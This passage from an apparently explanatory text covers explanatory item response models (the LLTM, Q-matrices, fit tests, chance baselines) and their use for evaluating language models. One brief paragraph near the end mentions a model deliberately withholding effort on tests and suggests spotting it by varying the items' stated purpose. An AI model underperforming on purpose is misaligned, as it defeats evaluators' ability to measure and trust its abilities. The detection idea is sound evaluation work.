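The features also affected some groups of pupils differently. In eight item models in each domain, the effect of the cover story differed between native pupils and those with a migration background. The language pupils spoke at home made much less difference, which suggests that familiarity with the depicted situation mattered more than vocabulary. The team tested many combinations at the 5 percent level, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The effects of radicals also changed with age.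 Carrying in addition made items harder in Grade 3 but had no significant effect in Grade 5, perhaps because older pupils had practised it so much.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known experiment of this kind on language models, *GSM-Symbolic*, used clones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions, into templates with names and numbers that could be changed. They generated 50 versions from each template and tested 25 language models on the resulting 5,000 items.

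Most models did worse on the new versions. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0 to 82.1 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0 to 94.9. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the language models were reproducing solution steps from their training data and could not reason logically. A drop in scores on clones is not enough to support this claim about process, because models might also do worse if they had seen the original questions in training or if the new numbers were harder to calculate with.

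In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) dispute the size of the drop, objecting that the significance test treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact. A score of 88 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's fall of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that their results are not significant under the test their critics prefer. The drops across many models are not independent evidence, because all the models answered versions of the same 100 questions.

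Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models and allowed each template to have its own difficulty. The change was significant for only 8 models, even before correcting for the number of tests. The other 12 may also have been affected, since a small drop is easy to miss with 100 templates.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had looked at the length of the answers and concluded that the range of numbers had not grown significantly. Długosz and colleagues defined a question's load as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in it as digits. A question containing 5, 12 and 60 has a load of 0.70 + 1.08 + 1.78 = 3.56, and replacing 60 with 600 raises it by 1. Once they controlled for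 load, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. One model, Phi-2, showed no significant drop when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer, which suggests that it had trouble with calculation.

The size of the numbers was thus a radical for some of these models, although the templates treated it as incidental, so a Q-matrix for these items needs a column for it. In other versions, Mirzadeh and colleagues deliberately varied difficulty by adding clauses to the questions, and accuracy usually fell. But they note that an extra clause does not always add exactly one reasoning step, so a count of the added clauses cannot replace a Q-matrix.

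*GSM-Symbolic* is still cited for its original finding, for example in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), but its scores are out of date, because the problems were already nearly too easy for the best models of 2024. The score of OpenAI's o1-mini rose from 93.0 to 94.5 percent on the new versions. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) found lower scores on altered GSM8K problems even when the number of reasoning steps was the same. But in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), the tested model handled school arithmetic reliably without running code. For such a model, somewhat larger numbers may be incidental after all, as carrying was for the Grade 5 pupils.

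### Checks before use

Each item needs a single defensible answer. After 1, 2, 4, the next number could be 8 if the numbers double or 7 if the step grows by one. A program can apply every rule in the process model to the visible part of a series and reject the item if two rules fit but give different answers. This check covers only the rules in the model. For example, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 can also continue with 31, the largest number of regions you can make inside a circle by joining six points on it with straight lines. The instructions should describe the kinds of rule to expect, or the answer options should exclude such continuations.

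For a language model, items in different cells of the design should also have about the same number of tokens. If three-rule items are longer than one-rule items, the effects of length and the number of rules are mixed up. In a matrix described in text, the researcher can give every figure a shape, a size and a colour, and keep two of them constant in the one-rule items. The description is then the same length whether one feature changes or all three do. The researcher has to count tokens separately for each model. Długosz and colleagues' load is only a rough substitute, because it doesn't account for where a tokenizer splits a number. Where the counts can't be matched, length should get its own column in the table.

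The items should be new to the solver. The *GSM-Symbolic* templates and questions are public, so later models may have trained on them. *LPDS* (2026) extended the templates' lists of names and objects, which gives more versions but leaves the solution steps unchanged, so a model that has learned the steps for one template can still reuse them. It is safer to generate items from new structures shortly before the test and keep them private, along with the random seeds that would reproduce them.

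In multiple-choice items, the options must not give away the answer. Suppose the answer is a large black square and a program makes each wrong option by changing one feature, which gives a small black square, a large white square and a large black circle. Three of the four options are large, three are black and three are square, so a solver can find the answer without looking at the matrix by choosing the most common value of each feature. Using all four combinations of two sizes and two colours avoids this, because each size and each colour appears twice. The researcher should also randomise the position of the answer, as Embretson did, and check that solvers who see only the options score no better than chance.

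A language model could write the items, but the items may not have the features the researcher asked for. Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation*, specified features such as vocabulary level, sentence length and the complexity of the reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5, prompted once per item, met about 78 percent of the requirements on average, but all of them in only 2.5 percent of the items. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, reached 92 percent when separate checks measured each draft and the model revised it until it passed. Some of those checks relied on a language model's judgement. Experts and a language model rated the items' difficulty, without data from test-takers.

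If the items lack the requested features, the Q-matrix doesn't describe the test people took, and the estimated difficulties of its operations mean little. A program should build items directly from their structure where it can, as with matrices and number series. If a language model then writes the cover story, the researcher should measure the features again in the finished text and correct the table before collecting any answers.

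## Fitting the linear logistic test model and judging the fit

Once the researcher has a Q-matrix and a set of answers, the LLTM gives an estimate of how much difficulty each operation adds. The model keeps the Rasch model's gap between ability and difficulty, θ − βᵢ, but breaks the difficulty of item i down:

βᵢ = qᵢ₁η₁ + qᵢ₂η₂ + … + qᵢₚηₚ + c

Here p is the number of operations. The weight qᵢ₁ is the Q-matrix entry for item i and operation 1. The basic parameter η₁ (eta) is the difficulty that each use of operation 1 adds. The constant c is the same for every item and sets the zero point of the scale. The researcher fixes the weights in advance and estimates the basic parameters from the answers.

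Suppose η₁ is 0.5, η₂ is 0.3 and c is −1. An item that needs operation 1 once and operation 2 twice has a difficulty of 0.5 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.1. An item that needs operation 1 once and operation 2 three times has a difficulty of 0.4. The difference of 0.3 is the same for any value of c.

The LLTM assumes that each use of an operation adds the same amount of difficulty in every item and for every solver, and that difficulties add rather than multiply. It also assumes that operations don't get easier with practice during the test. *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning* describes a family of models that allow for such practice effects, with the LLTM as the special case that has none.

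### Estimating the basic parameters

Researchers usually estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. The solvers' abilities are also unknown, and there may be thousands of them. Fischer, in *The Linear Logistic Test Model*, handles this with conditional maximum likelihood, which compares only solvers with the same score.

A two-item example shows how conditional maximum likelihood separates item difficulty from ability. If item 2 is one unit harder than item 1, about 73 percent of the solvers who got exactly one of them right will have got item 1 right, and 27 percent item 2. The split is the same for strong and weak solvers because ability cancels out of the ratio. If the items differ in the Q-matrix only because item 2 needs one operation that item 1 does not, that operation's basic parameter is the natural logarithm of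 73/27, or about 1. Solvers who got both items right, or both wrong, provide no information about the difference in difficulty. Conditional maximum likelihood extends this comparison to all items and all scores at once.

Ability cancels out only if the Rasch model holds, so the researcher should check that first. If the model doesn't hold, the item difficulties have no clear meaning and there is little point in breaking them down.

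### A reading test with four operations

In their tutorial, Baghaei and Kubinger work through an example using 1,550 people's answers to 12 reading items from an English test for applicants to PhD programmes at Tehran University. The Rasch model passed its check because the difficulties estimated from high scorers and from low scorers did not differ significantly (p = 0.32). They then drew up a Q-matrix with four operations, which they labelled only by number.

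The estimated basic parameters are −0.176 for operation 1, 0.435 for operation 2, 0.85 for operation 3 and 0.360 for operation 4. (The software reports easiness, so the signs here are reversed.) Item 1 needs operations 1 and 4, so its difficulty is −0.176 + 0.360 = 0.184. Item 2 needs operations 2 and 4, which gives 0.435 + 0.360 = 0.795. The 12 items have only seven different rows in the Q-matrix:

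| Items | Operations needed | Difficulty from the LLTM |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 1, 4 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 6, 12 | 1, 3 | 0.67 |
| 2, 3, 7 | 2, 4 | 0.80 |
| 5, 11 | 3 | 0.85 |
| 4, 10 | 3, 4 | 1.21 |

The negative value for operation 1 is a warning sign. Taken literally, it means that an extra step makes items 6 and 12 easier than items 5 and 11.

Baghaei and Kubinger judged the fit of the LLTM by comparing it with the Rasch model, which gives every item its own difficulty. The Rasch model always fits at least as well because it has more parameters. Here it has 11, since one of the 12 difficulties only sets the zero point, and the LLTM has 4. A likelihood-ratio test shows whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would produce. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed answers, was −8290.0 for the Rasch model and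 −8844.1 for the LLTM. The test statistic is twice the difference, or 1108.2. With 7 extra parameters, it would exceed 14.07 only 5 percent of the time if the LLTM were true, so the test rejects the LLTM.

If the LLTM were true, the statistic would average 7, the number of extra parameters. The other 1,101 units come from misfit, about 0.71 per person. A sample of only 100 people would therefore give a statistic of about 78, still far above the critical value of 14.07, so the large sample does not explain the result.

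The difficulties from the two models correlated 0.584, so the four operations accounted for 34 percent of the variance in the Rasch difficulties. Baghaei and Kubinger call this correlation rather small. It looks even worse next to the correlation that a Q-matrix with no theory behind it would produce.

### How much a meaningless Q-matrix explains

The LLTM explains differences between items, so the sample size for the process model is the number of items. The reading test had 1,550 people but only 12 items. This comparison is not from the tutorial but is based on a standard result about regression.

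With n items, there are n − 1 independent differences in difficulty to explain. A regression with p columns can match some of this variation even if the columns are meaningless. If the researcher shuffles the rows of the Q-matrix, so that each item gets the row of some other item, the regression will on average explain p/(n − 1) of the variance. For 12 items and four operations, this is 4/11, or 36 percent, slightly more than the 34 percent that the actual Q-matrix explained.

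An LLTM maximises the probability of the answers, not the correlation with the Rasch difficulties, so a regression of those difficulties on the same Q-matrix would explain at least 34 percent of their variance and perhaps more. It would have to explain a lot more to be convincing, because by the usual F test about 5 percent of meaningless Q-matrices would explain more than 70 percent in a test this short.

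Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017), in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, had already proposed random Q-matrices as a baseline. They fitted the LLTM itself with thousands of random matrices for each of two tests, a listening test with 23 items and six operations and a reading test with 17 items and five operations. The average correlation between the LLTM and Rasch difficulties was about 0.50 for listening and 0.54 for reading. The formula p/(n − 1) gives 27 and 31 percent of the variance, or correlations of 0.52 and 0.56, so it is a good approximation for the LLTM too.

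The same calculation can be made for Fischer's calculus test, with its 29 items and eight operations:

| Test | Items | Operations | Average for meaningless Q-matrices | Exceeded by 5% of them | Actual Q-matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (Tehran) | 12 | 4 | 36% | 70% | 34% |
| Reading (second test) | 17 | 5 | 31% | 59% | 52% |
| Listening | 23 | 6 | 27% | 51% | 72% |
| Calculus | 29 | 8 | 29% | 49% | 76% |

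The listening and calculus Q-matrices clearly did better than chance, while the one for the second reading test just missed significance at the 5 percent level. Baghaei and Hohensinn suggest a minimum correlation of 0.78 for a meaningful Q-matrix. This suits their two tests, but the right minimum depends on the numbers of items and operations. It would be about 0.84 for the 12-item test and much lower for a long test with few operations. A better approach is for researchers to shuffle their own Q-matrix a thousand times and compare the real one's correlation with those of the shuffled versions.

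Items from the same structure have the same row in the Q-matrix and usually similar difficulties, so the researcher should shuffle whole structures. Loe and colleagues had 49 number-series items and five operations, for which the formula gives a baseline of 10 percent of the variance. But the items came from only 11 item models, which raises the baseline to 5/10, or 50 percent, and about 5 percent of meaningless Q-matrices would explain more than 83 percent of the variance. The published Rasch difficulties, averaged within each model, correlate about 0.96 with the LLTM's values, which is 92 percent of the variance. The number-series theory passes this harder test, though by a smaller margin than one might expect from 49 items.

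The baseline also shows why trying many Q-matrices is risky. The experts' matrix for the listening test gave a correlation of 0.85, but the best random matrix reached 0.89. The researcher needs new items to detect such a chance fit. If a new sample of people answered the same items, the item difficulties would be nearly the same, so the random matrix would fit nearly as well again.

### Embretson's matrix items

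Embretson built her matrix items from a process model, so they are a fairer test of the method. From the answers to 90 of them, Embretson estimated this equation:

difficulty = −2.142 + 0.715 × (number of rules) + 0.784 × (abstract) − 0.748 × (fusion) − 0.373 × (distortion)

The last three features are 1 if the item has them and 0 otherwise. Item 254 has three rules and an overlay. The overlay had no significant effect on difficulty, so the item's predicted difficulty is −2.142 + 2.145, or about 0. Item 423 has four rules and is abstract, so its predicted difficulty is −2.142 + 2.860 + 0.784 = 1.50.

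The signs for fusion and distortion are odd, because these features should make items harder, not easier. Since the display never varied within a structure, the two estimates may reflect other properties of the structures that had fused or distorted figures.

This equation comes from an extension of the LLTM in which the features also predict each item's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The model multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by about 0.77 for item 254 and 1.21 for item 423, mainly because overlays lower discrimination. A solver of ability 1 would therefore solve item 254 about 68 percent of the time and item 423 about 35 percent of the time.

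Embretson compared five models of the same answers. The table gives minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower numbers mean a better fit. The fourth column gives each model's improvement over the simplest model as a share of the full model's improvement.

| Model | Parameters | −2 × log-likelihood | Share of improvement | Embretson's fit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items alike | 2 | 31,382 | 0% | – |
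| LLTM | 7 | 28,768 | 44% | 0.71 |
| Process model with varying discrimination | 12 | 28,523 | 48% | 0.74 |
| Separate values for each structure | 60 | 26,152 | 88% | 0.94 |
| Separate values for each item | 180 | 25,406 | 100% | 1.00 |

The fit index makes the process model look better than the shares of improvement do because it matches the square root of such a share. This makes it more like a correlation than a percentage of variance. The values 0.71 and 0.74 also use the structure model as the upper limit, while 0.94 uses the full model. With the full model as the limit, they would be 0.66 and 0.69.

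The structure model is nevertheless the right upper limit for judging the process model, because a theory of operations can't explain differences between items with the same operations. The LLTM achieved about 50 percent of the structure model's improvement in likelihood, and allowing discrimination to vary raised this to 55 percent. With five features and 30 structures, the share expected by chance is 5/29, or 17 percent. This comparison is rough because improvement in likelihood is not the same as explained variance. Still, Embretson's features clearly carry information about difficulty, although they miss about half of what distinguishes the structures.

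### Why the test nearly always rejects the LLTM

Researchers rarely find an LLTM that passes the likelihood-ratio test, though the test itself is mostly sound. In *A Note on the Sampling Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test*, Alexandrowicz (2009) simulated answers for which the LLTM was exactly true, using dozens of Q-matrices. The test generally rejected the LLTM about as often as it should. The exception was a matrix with 12 very similar columns for 16 items, for which the test rejected a true LLTM about 10 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Alexandrowicz advises researchers to run such a simulation for their own Q-matrix.

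The test rejects so often because no short list of operations captures difficulty exactly, and a large enough sample will reveal any error. Suppose the misfit adds only 0.01 to the statistic per person, compared with 0.71 in the Tehran test. With 7 extra parameters, 200 people would give a statistic of about 9, which is not significant. With 5,000 people it would be about 57, and the test would decisively reject the same LLTM. Baghaei and Kubinger mention a fractions test taken by 2,612 Taiwanese students, where the likelihood-ratio test rejected the LLTM even though the difficulties from the two models correlated 0.95.

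Fischer and Formann argued in 1982 that researchers should not make too much of these rejections, because the statistical tests use large samples to check hypotheses with few parameters, and any threshold for significance is arbitrary. In their view, it matters more whether the basic parameters stay stable across items and groups of people, and whether they help in building tests and theories. This is a good answer for the fractions test, where the misfit was small, but not for the Tehran test, where four operations explained no more than meaningless ones would.

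Fischer and Formann also objected to testing whether the correlation differs from zero, since a true LLTM implies a correlation of 1 apart from sampling error. When Baghaei and Hohensinn simulated answers from an LLTM, the correlation averaged 0.995 for the listening test and 0.985 for the reading test. A correlation of 0.85 in real data is therefore far from what a complete theory would produce, even though it is better than chance.

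When the model is rejected, researchers often look for columns missing from the Q-matrix. In Kubinger's analysis of a university statistics exam, the model did not fit when the Q-matrix contained only solution steps, such as checking whether the data were paired. It fitted as well as the Rasch model after he added features such as the item's position in the booklet and the length of its text. These features may well affect difficulty, but they are not steps in statistical reasoning. Each new column also raises the chance baseline by 1/(n − 1), so the researcher has to repeat the shuffling with the enlarged Q-matrix.

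### Giving each item its own error

The second LLTM that Loe and colleagues fitted to the number series, in which items can deviate from the prediction, adds an error term to the formula:

βᵢ = qᵢ₁η₁ + qᵢ₂η₂ + … + qᵢₚηₚ + c + εᵢ

The error εᵢ is the part of item i's difficulty that the operations do not explain. The researcher assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution around zero and estimates its variance instead of a separate parameter for each error. A smaller variance means that the operations explain more of the items' difficulty.

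For the number series, adding this one parameter improved the likelihood-ratio statistic by 1,444. Loe and colleagues also compared the models on the AIC and the BIC, which both penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better on both.

| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch model | 50 | 13,321 | 13,702 |
| LLTM | 7 | 14,902 | 14,955 |
| LLTM with item error | 8 | 13,460 | 13,521 |

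The plain LLTM ranks last on both the AIC and the BIC. The version with item error ranks above the Rasch model on the BIC, which penalises parameters more heavily, but below it on the AIC.

The item errors also made the basic parameters for the number series much less certain in this version. The plain LLTM assumes that the Q-matrix fully explains difficulty, so any consistent difference between two sets of items counts as evidence about the operations. In the version with item error, the difference may come from the particular items the researcher happened to use.

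Adding more solvers cannot remove this uncertainty. Suppose a researcher estimates an operation by comparing five items that need it with five that do not, and the item errors have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is then at least √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63, even with a million solvers. With 50 items in each set, it could fall to 0.20. Researchers should therefore report the version with item error, especially when collecting more answers is easy.

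Even these standard errors can be too small if items from the same structure deviate in the same direction, as they did in Loe and colleagues' item models 9 and 11. A second error term, shared by all items of a structure, would account for this.

### Wrong entries in the Q-matrix

A real Q-matrix is likely to contain some wrong entries, unlike those considered so far, which were either right or meaningless. Suppose an operation adds 1 unit of difficulty and the researcher codes four items as needing it. If one of the four does not need it, the group is on average only 0.75 units harder than comparable items without the operation, and the estimated effect drops to about 0.75. With 20 items in the group, one such error would lower the estimate only to about 0.95.

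This helps to explain why wrong entries did more harm in Baker's 1993 simulation when the matrix was mostly zeros, since each operation then appears in few items. Baker also found that the number of people made little difference. Macdonald (2013), in *The Performance of the Linear Logistic Test Model*, simulated matrices with up to 15 percent wrong entries and found no effect of density, but the matrices were 46 and 60 percent filled, so neither was really sparse. Leaving out needed operations did less damage than adding unneeded ones, and the LLTM worked well with 40 or more items.

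Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Attribute Estimation*, ran a similar simulation for the LLTM with item error. Wrong entries in the matrix biased the estimates of the basic parameters, again mostly when they listed operations that items did not need. But the correlation between the estimated and true parameters hardly changed. A claim that one operation is harder than another is therefore safer than a claim about how much difficulty either one adds.

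Good overall fit does not show that the individual entries in the Q-matrix are right. Baghaei and Hohensinn moved between two and seven of the 23 rows in the listening matrix to the wrong items. The average correlation with the Rasch difficulties fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, and some of the altered matrices fitted better than the original. Researchers can also check one entry at a time with a test suggested by Glas and Verhelst and described in *Identifiability of non linear logistic test models* (2000). It tests whether the fit would improve if the entry were estimated from the data. However, different changes to a Q-matrix can improve the fit equally, so researchers still have to use the theory to decide which change makes sense.

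### Predicting item structures left out of the fit

When an LLTM fits well and beats the shuffled matrices, the researcher can conclude that the features in the Q-matrix predict item difficulty. This does not establish how people solve the items, because different procedures can produce the same difficulties. The features should also predict difficulty for combinations of operations that were not used in the estimation. The researcher can check this by leaving out one structure, fitting the LLTM to the others, predicting the difficulty of the omitted one, and repeating this for each structure. The baseline is the error from guessing the average difficulty of the other structures.

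We can do a rough version of this check with the difficulties Loe and colleagues published. Item model 10 needs parallel sequences and a changing step, as in 2 15 4 17 7 19 11 21 16, where two series alternate and the steps in one of them keep growing. Item models 6 and 7 combine a changing step with succession instead, and their average difficulty is −0.65. Replacing succession with parallel sequences adds 2.7 units of difficulty when we compare item model 5 with item model 3, and 2.8 when we compare models 12 and 13 with models 9 and 11. Adding 2.8 to −0.65 gives a predicted difficulty of about 2.1 for item model 10.

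The actual average for item model 10 was 0.67, so the prediction was about 1.4 units too high. Guessing the average of the other ten item models would have missed by less than 0.8. The LLTM that Loe and colleagues fitted to all the items gives a closer estimate of 0.51, but the items from item model 10 helped to set its parameters. Those five items ranged from −0.86 to 1.97, so their average is uncertain and the prediction error could be due to chance. It could also mean that the effect of parallel sequences depends on the kind of step.

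To use this check on every structure, the researcher has to plan enough combinations of operations that the difficulty of any structure left out can be predicted from the rest. Item model 8 is the only one with neither succession nor parallel sequences, so its difficulty cannot be predicted from the other item models. The same is true of item model 4, the only one without a constant or changing step.

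## Collecting answers when the test-takers are language models

Fischer developed the LLTM for groups of people who each answer a few dozen items once. A language model, by contrast, can answer thousands of generated items without tiring and, if each item comes in a fresh conversation, without learning from earlier ones. But there are far fewer independently built models than people. An evaluator can either give many items to one model or treat many models as a population.

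### One model, many items

With a single model, ability is a constant, and the LLTM becomes an ordinary logistic regression of right and wrong answers on the columns of the Q-matrix:

log-odds of a correct answer = a − (qᵢ₁η₁ + qᵢ₂η₂ + … + qᵢₚηₚ)

The intercept a combines the model's ability with the constant c from the LLTM. The basic parameters have the same meaning as before, but they describe only this model with this prompt and these settings. Suppose a model solves 190 of 200 matrix items with one rule and 172 of 200 with two. The log-odds are ln(190/10) = 2.94 and ln(172/28) = 1.82, so the extra rule adds about 1.1 units of difficulty, with a standard error of about 0.4. Researchers have used this kind of regression on shift ciphers.

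This design suits claims about how a single model solves the items, because the estimates use only that model's answers. The estimates are still averages over items, so a model that switches between procedures can produce a pattern of answers that matches none of them.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues profile models individually in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Its ratings agreed well with a consensus of human raters. For each of 15 models, they then fitted curves showing how success falls as demand rises. But the scales describe broad demands, so a model that fails when the demand for logical reasoning is high could be failing at any step of the argument.

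### Many models as a population

In the population design, each language model takes the place of a person, and the evaluator can fit the Rasch model and the LLTM as usual. The resulting difficulties are averages over the language models tested, so they may not describe any individual one, just as averages over people may not describe any individual person.

The only published LLTM for a population of language models appears to be in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026). MMLU is a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They then regressed difficulty on nine features that a program extracted from the text, such as the density of names and a score for how long a chain of reasoning the wording suggests. They describe this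 as an LLTM with an error term. The features explained 3.57 percent of the variance in difficulty.

Difficulty estimates from two random halves of the models correlated 0.99, so noise in the estimates does not explain this result. The features do carry some information, since nine meaningless columns would explain only about 0.06 percent of the variance in 14,042 independent items, by the formula from the previous section. But a question's subject alone predicts 13.5 percent. Nobody wrote these questions to vary the nine features, and many of them depend on whether the model knows a fact. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well an LLTM would work on items built from a process model. No published study appears to have tried that with a population of language models.

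Like Fischer, Paquin and Jain also tried to estimate everything in one step, but they did not trust the result. When they ran the estimation for longer, two of the nine estimated differences between science subjects and other subjects changed sign. The error terms for individual items had absorbed variation that the features might have explained.

Only 869 of the 1,000 models were distinct, and these came from 50 combinations of model family and size. Models built on the same base probably share many of its errors and so are not independent respondents. Llama models made up 319 of the 1,000, so the average difficulties disproportionately reflect what is hard for Llama models. An evaluator can reduce this problem by taking one model from each family, or by resampling whole families when calculating standard errors.

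Repeated runs of one model make an even worse population. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), Zhou, Liu and colleagues had eight model configurations each answer a 15-item fractions test 536 times, to match a dataset of 536 pupils. When the prompt asked only for a typical pupil's answers, the answers were too accurate and too similar. For Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with thinking switched on, the rank correlation between the simulated item difficulties and the pupils' was only 0.24. It rose to 0.86 when each prompt listed which of five skills the imaginary pupil had mastered. Prompting with skill lists may help test developers try out items cheaply. But the answers aren't evidence of how the model itself subtracts fractions, because the prompt specifies which steps to get wrong.

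*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) found a similar lack of variety on rating-scale items. It used infit, a statistic that is close to 1 when answers vary as much as a Rasch-type model predicts. For the language model's answers, infit was below 0.70 on six of the seven items in each subscale.

Guessing can distort the results of either design. Paquin and Jain regressed each model's answers to the science and mathematics questions on the reasoning-chain score. Accuracy appeared to fall much more with longer chains for stronger models, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope, but this pattern came mostly from the four answer options, which let a model that can't solve any of the questions score 25 percent by guessing. The correlation was −0.90 even when they simulated answers in which the chain affected all models equally.

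Suppose an operation adds one unit of difficulty for every model, and a model that can't work out the answer guesses among four options. For a strong model, the success rate might fall from 96.4 to 91.1 percent, and an ordinary logistic regression would estimate the added difficulty as 0.98 units. For a weak model, the rate might fall from 33.9 to 28.6 percent, and the estimate would be only 0.25 units. After Paquin and Jain built guessing into their statistical model, only a small difference between strong and weak models remained. Open-ended items, such as number series, largely avoid the problem.

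### Temperature and repeated samples

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature setting determines how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. A success rate of 80 percent on items of a given kind then means that the model solves 80 percent of those items. At higher temperatures, the same rate might instead mean that it solves each item on 80 percent of attempts.

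Repeating items, like adding solvers, cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from item errors, because it adds no new items. If these errors have a standard deviation of 1 and success rates are near 50 percent, asking ten items 100 times each gives a standard error of about 0.64 for an operation that half the items need. Asking 1,000 different items once each gives 0.14.

Repeats are still useful because they show how much the items differ. If the model answers each item 20 times, the evaluator can use the share of correct answers in place of the free Rasch difficulty and check how much of the variation in that share the operations explain. Repeats also show whether the model makes the same mistake each time or a different one.

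Models cannot always be run at the same temperature. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used 0 for most models, but OpenAI's o1 models accepted only 1, and the developers of another family recommended 0.6. Differences between those models' results may partly reflect the temperature settings.

### Prompts, tools and reasoning traces

The prompt can change which items are hard. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of MMLU questions in English and six other languages. The share of questions whose relative difficulty differed significantly from English ranged from 21 percent in Spanish to 69 percent in Swahili. An evaluator who wants a process claim to cover more than one prompt should estimate the basic parameters under several wordings and check that they agree.

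If a model is allowed to run code, the computer can carry out steps that the Q-matrix assigns to the model. The estimates then describe the model and the computer together.

Whether to allow reasoning traces is a harder choice, because switching them off may change how a model solves problems as well as how often it succeeds. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared the two modes on MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematical proofs. With its usual trace, the model proved 34.8 percent of the statements in one attempt each. With the trace suppressed, it proved 36.4 percent when it could make several attempts and a program checked the proofs, and it used about a quarter as many tokens in total. Similar scores can therefore come from one long attempt or several short ones. An evaluator who wants to know how a deployed model reasons should test it in the mode people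 use and treat any other mode as a separate solver.

### When the model is nearly always right

If a model solves every item, the regression has no errors to explain and the basic parameters can't be estimated. The estimates become imprecise well before that point, because an item's contribution to them is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so about 25 items with p at 0.99 provide as much information as one with p at 0.5.

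Language models now make few or no errors on many tasks designed for people. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) left out 168 arithmetic problems because all the reasoning models were at ceiling. On a relational reasoning task, each of six models made only five to eight errors, too few to estimate the effects of several operations.

The evaluator can make items harder by adding operations, but long items may mostly measure slips. If a model fails at each step once in 1,000 times, it will fail about 10 percent of items with 100 steps. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues call this stacking "amalgamation". Ten simple additions scored as one item are harder than one addition, although they demand no more skill at arithmetic. Using a weaker model or forbidding the trace would also produce errors, but they would come from a different solver than the one being tested.

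Perfect accuracy can still rule out a procedure if the items are chosen for that purpose. For example, a model that always names the middle colour in rows like 5, 2, 8 is not sorting the codes. But perfect accuracy can't show which of the model's steps are hard.

### Errors that have nothing to do with the operations

A model may refuse to answer, run out of tokens or give an answer that the scoring program can't read. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) counted incomplete answers as wrong, which makes sense for measuring how useful a model is. But for claims about how a model solves items, this scoring can make an operation seem difficult when it isn't. If a model needs 600 tokens for each rule of a matrix and the limit is 2,000, it can finish items with three rules but not four, so the fourth rule will seem very hard even if the model infers every rule correctly.

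Many of a model's answers can be impossible to score. Wang could score only 119 of the answers that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave to 400 visual puzzles. The evaluator should record refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable answers separately, and check whether they become more common as items need more operations. If they do, leaving them out makes hard items look easier than they are, because the hard items that remain are the ones the model could handle.

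A model that withholds effort is harder to spot, since a deliberately poor answer can look like an ordinary mistake. One check is to present the same items with different stated purposes. If the success rate changes, some of the errors do not come from the operations.

### Token counts as a counterpart to response time

Psychologists often use response times to study how people solve items they nearly always get right. A language model's running time depends mostly on the hardware, so researchers count the tokens in its reasoning trace instead. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between human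 time and token count averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 across types, though the higher figure is based on only seven averages.

Hu and Wang summarise several objections to the result. Vankov and colleagues noted that models write long traces even for 2 + 2, and that changing a model's effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. They concluded that trace length may reflect learned verbosity. Dujmović argued that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism. De Varda and colleagues accept that the match does not extend to the algorithm, but maintain that it is a robust finding about how much work each problem requires. The trace also may not faithfully record the computation.

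For a process model to fit, token counts must rise with the number of operations an item requires, whether or not people slow down on the same items. Hu and Wang tested this on arithmetic with two OpenAI models, comparing addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, problems with two and three numbers, and problems with one-digit and two-digit numbers. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. But these comparisons are 16 contrasts repeated at three effort settings, and the settings barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces. Their small effect also weakens the paper's main conclusion, that a model's match with people doesn't depend on effort.

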